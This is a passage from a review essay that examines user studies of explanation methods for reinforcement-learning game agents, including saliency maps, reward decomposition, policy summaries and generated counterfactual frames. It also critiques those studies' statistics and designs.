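After seeing the maps, 21 of the 31 students also named the hint pixels as the main thing the faulty network used. This study tested whether people could detect a flaw, and the result is encouraging but weak. Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test. Of the 26 students who chose a network after seeing the maps, 18 were right, and guessing would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

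The flaw was also easy to see on a saliency map, because the map highlighted a part of the screen where the game has no objects. The Pong shortcut would be much harder to find this way, since viewers expect the opponent's paddle to be highlighted.

### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on 40 people. The agent was a double DQN that also received the detected objects as input. In the first task, people watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pacman and judged whether three frames of object maps came from it. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the task to 65.5% in the second. This suggests that people can connect the maps to the game, though not easily.

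The second task measured how often people predicted moves correctly. Everyone watched a clip that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw them as object maps. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, but the difference was not significant.

The object maps left out the maze and didn't show what each object was, so the people who saw them did as well as the screenshot group with less of the usual information. But nobody saw the screenshots and the maps together, which is how a person would normally use them. The map group did better on two of the ten clips and the screenshot group on one. None of these three differences is significant after the usual correction for ten comparisons, which requires a *p*-value below 0.005, because the smallest was 0.007.

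Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, measured both prediction and understanding in 124 participants who had never taken an AI course. The agent was value-based but played a small strategy game that the researchers had written, where it had to attack one of four quadrants each turn. It learned with SARSA, which is related to the method behind DQNs but learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its random exploratory moves.

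The study compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value by type of reward:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here *c* runs over six types, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and a separate network estimates each part. If one attack is expected to earn 120 points from enemy damage and −40 from harm to friends, and another 90 and −5, the totals are 80 and 85. Bars for the separate parts show that the agent prefers the second attack because it does less harm to friends. This method can't be added to an ordinary DQN after training, because the agent has to learn the parts separately during training.

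One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (*p* = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars had a significant effect (*p* = 0.012) and the maps a marginal one (*p* = 0.086).

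The bars also showed a flaw in the agent's value estimates. The agent predicted large penalties for hurting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because SARSA had included accidental harm from random exploration in those estimates. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

Participants did less well at prediction. They predicted each of 14 moves before seeing the explanation for it, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier moves. No group improved over time. On two counterintuitive moves, every group scored at or below the 25% expected from random guessing. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

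Anderson and colleagues introduced the maps to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". Critics dispute this interpretation, and because participants were given it, the study can't show whether people would have arrived at it themselves. Puri and colleagues also tested their SARFA maps on people, but the task was chess.

### Saliency added to summaries of play

Someone also has to decide which moments of play to show. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether this choice matters more than the saliency map. They trained three DQNs on Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One got the normal score, one got points only for power pills, and one got an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

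They made two kinds of video summary for each DQN. One kind showed randomly chosen moments. The other showed varied moments in which the choice of action mattered most, according to the gap between the two highest Q-values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a Q(s,a)$$

Half the 133 participants saw the summaries with saliency maps on top, made with the sparser version of relevance propagation. They picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, chose which of two agents should play for them, and rated their satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5:

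| Summary | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction after picking objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random moments with saliency | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important moments with saliency | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

The study measured understanding, well-placed trust and satisfaction, but not prediction. Choosing important moments clearly helped people pick the right objects. Adding saliency did not significantly improve any of the three measures. The rise from 54% to 65% came closest to significance (*p* = 0.062). Written descriptions of the agents also scored somewhat higher when saliency accompanied important moments (2.13 against 1.50, *p* = 0.088).

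The scoring may have put the maps at a disadvantage. For the power-pill agent, participants gained a point for naming Pacman or power pills and lost one for naming anything else. But the maps mostly marked the area around Pacman, regardless of what was there, so someone who read them accurately could have lost points for naming nearby ghosts or ordinary pills. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not attend to the objects it gets rewards for, and that nobody has a true record of its reasoning to compare answers with.

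Many participants also seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than one in three of their justifications for answers about an agent's strategy mentioned the highlighting. Among the 17 people with AI training who completed the agent comparison, those who saw the maps did better than those who didn't, but this is only weak evidence because each group had just four or five of these people.

A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition because of these results.

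### Generating a frame that changes the agent's mind

If Pacman takes a detour, a saliency map may mark both a ghost and a pill without showing which one caused the detour. An altered frame without the ghost, in which the agent would take the direct route, is a more specific explanation. Researchers call such a frame a counterfactual state. It should differ from the original as little as possible and lead the agent to choose a different action.

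Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generated such frames for A3C agents, which are actor-critic. Their method has three steps:

1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. A second network tries to work out the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent it. The numbers should then describe the scene but leave out whatever determines the action.
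2. A generator learns to rebuild the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It needs the probabilities because the encoder has removed that information.
3. To explain a decision, the program gives the generator the same 16 numbers with different probabilities, and the generator draws the altered frame.

The new probabilities have to be ones the agent might plausibly produce. Olson and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress the agent's hidden activations, and searched for a compressed point *z* close to the original *z*₀ at which the agent would favour the new action *a′*:

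$$z^*=\arg\min_z\Big\{\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2+\log\big(1-\pi(z,a')\big)\Big\}$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the probability of the new action, π(*z*, *a′*), rises.

In one user study, 30 people rated the realism of Space Invaders images from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated ones 4.00. In another, 60 people watched a normal agent and one that couldn't see its own ship, judged which was faulty, and judged again after seeing 20 frames. Half the participants saw altered frames that had been generated. The others saw real frames from a store of 25 million, chosen because the agent's activations were similar but its action was different.

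| Altered frames | Found the faulty agent, before | After | Named the exact fault, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Real | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

No participant had identified the exact fault beforehand. Both groups went through the same procedure, so a second attempt alone can't explain the improvement with generated frames. One passage of the paper also reports a significant improvement with real frames, but the counts show a decline. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and participants found them confusing.

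The generated frames revealed the fault because the faulty agent's ship never moved in them. Participants only had to notice which object stayed the same, which is simpler than working out a strategy.

### Frames the game cannot produce

One Seaquest frame that Olson and colleagues generated contains two submarines, which never happens in the game or the training data. The generator learns which pixels tend to go with each scene and action, but it doesn't apply the game's rules. If the scene is associated with a submarine in one place and the new action with a submarine in another, the generator can draw both as a compromise. Small objects such as bullets also sometimes vanish, because leaving them out adds little to the error that training reduces.

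Generated frames therefore have the same weakness as blurred ones, although they look more natural. There is also no guarantee that the agent would take the new action when shown the frame, because Olson and colleagues never check this directly during training.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, proposed a simpler method based on software that turns pictures of horses into zebras. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent chose, so that all the "left" frames form one category and all the "up" frames another. A generator *G* learns to convert frames between categories while a second network judges whether the result looks real and which action it belongs to. Converting a frame to the new action *a′* and back to the original action *a* should also restore it, so training reduces this difference:

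$$L_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s-G(G(s,a'),a)\big\rVert_1$$

This discourages changes unrelated to the action. When Huber and colleagues fed the frames back to five agents, 46% to 70% of the frames produced the intended action, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for Olson and colleagues' method. So for some agents, more than half of the new frames still failed as explanations. One likely reason is that the generator learns from the second network's guesses about the action, not from the agent.

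Even these percentages are uncertain. The agents take four frames as input, but the method generates only one, so the researchers stacked four copies of it. Nothing moves across the four copies, and that alone may change the agent's action. Stacking four copies of the unaltered frame would show how often this happens.

Their user study used two DQNs and an agent trained with ACER, an actor-critic method, all playing Ms. Pacman. Participants saw five moments from each agent's play and had to name the object that mattered most to its strategy. Participants who saw no altered frames averaged 0.80 out of 3, those who saw Olson and colleagues' frames averaged 1.18, and those who saw the new frames averaged 1.65. The difference between the group with no altered frames and the group with the new frames was significant (*p* = 0.001).

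The frames neither helped people choose the right agent for a task nor made them more satisfied. People who saw Olson and colleagues' frames understood more than those who saw none but were significantly less satisfied, so satisfaction ratings alone would have been misleading about which explanations worked.

The gain in understanding may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and removed those who never looked at the altered frames, gave nonsensical answers or finished far too quickly. The first rule couldn't apply to the group that had no altered frames. They removed seven people from the group with altered frames and none from the group without them, so the comparison may partly be between more and less careful participants.

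### Pictures of what the agent expected

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generated images in another way. Their agents used DreamerV3, an actor-critic method that also learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The researchers trained a second model to work in reverse, predicting the previous state from the next state and the action between them. Given the move a person wanted and its result, the reverse model generates an image of the situation that should have come before.

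The agents made coffee from odd ingredients in a small grid world. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted them to one layout, then moved, removed or blocked an object so that they failed. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each failure, and 37 also saw the generated images. Each participant had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

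Participants correctly identified the cause of a failure 65% of the time with the images, compared with 27% without them. Accuracy was lowest when an unnecessary object was removed, at 27% with the images and 3% without. People with the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort.

However, the reverse model had trained only on the original layout, so its images tended to show where things used to be. Participants could find the answer by comparing two pictures, without understanding how the agent made decisions. Adding a third group that saw an ordinary screenshot of the original layout would test whether the generated images help more than a screenshot does. Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use such images to change an agent's surroundings and so correct its behaviour, but they did not test this.

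### Whether viewers agree

None of these studies measured how often independent viewers of the same map arrive at the same explanation, so none tested the charge of subjectivity directly. Anderson and colleagues report agreement above 80%, but this was between two researchers sorting participants' answers into categories. In the 2021 study by Huber and colleagues, a coder found 67 different ideas in about 400 descriptions of agents. That suggests variety, but the descriptions covered three agents and four kinds of video, so the count doesn't measure disagreement about one map.

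In that study's pilot tests, some people took widely scattered saliency as a sign of a good agent that considers a lot of information, but the researchers thought it meant the agent hadn't yet learned what matters.

One clip from Iyer and colleagues' experiment allows a rough calculation. Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots, and it went down. Of the 20 people who saw object maps, 12 predicted this. Even if the other eight all gave the same answer, the chance that two randomly chosen viewers agreed was:

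$$\frac{12\times 11+8\times 7}{20\times 19}\approx 0.49$$

Of the 20 people who saw screenshots, 15 predicted left, so two of them picked at random would agree at least 55% of the time. All but one of their explanations for going left mentioned the cherry. The people without maps agreed more, but on the wrong answer, so agreement is not evidence that an explanation is correct. Disagreement does show that the map alone isn't enough to determine the answer. These predictions also come from a single clip, and two people can predict the same move for different reasons.

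A proper measurement would give the same maps to people working separately, have them write down explanations, and have coders who don't know the study's purpose decide which ones match. Some matches would occur by chance, so the usual statistic corrects for them:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. κ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. If 60% of pairs match and chance would give 40%, κ is about 0.33. Another group should explain the same clips without saliency maps, because people who know the game may agree about an agent even without them.
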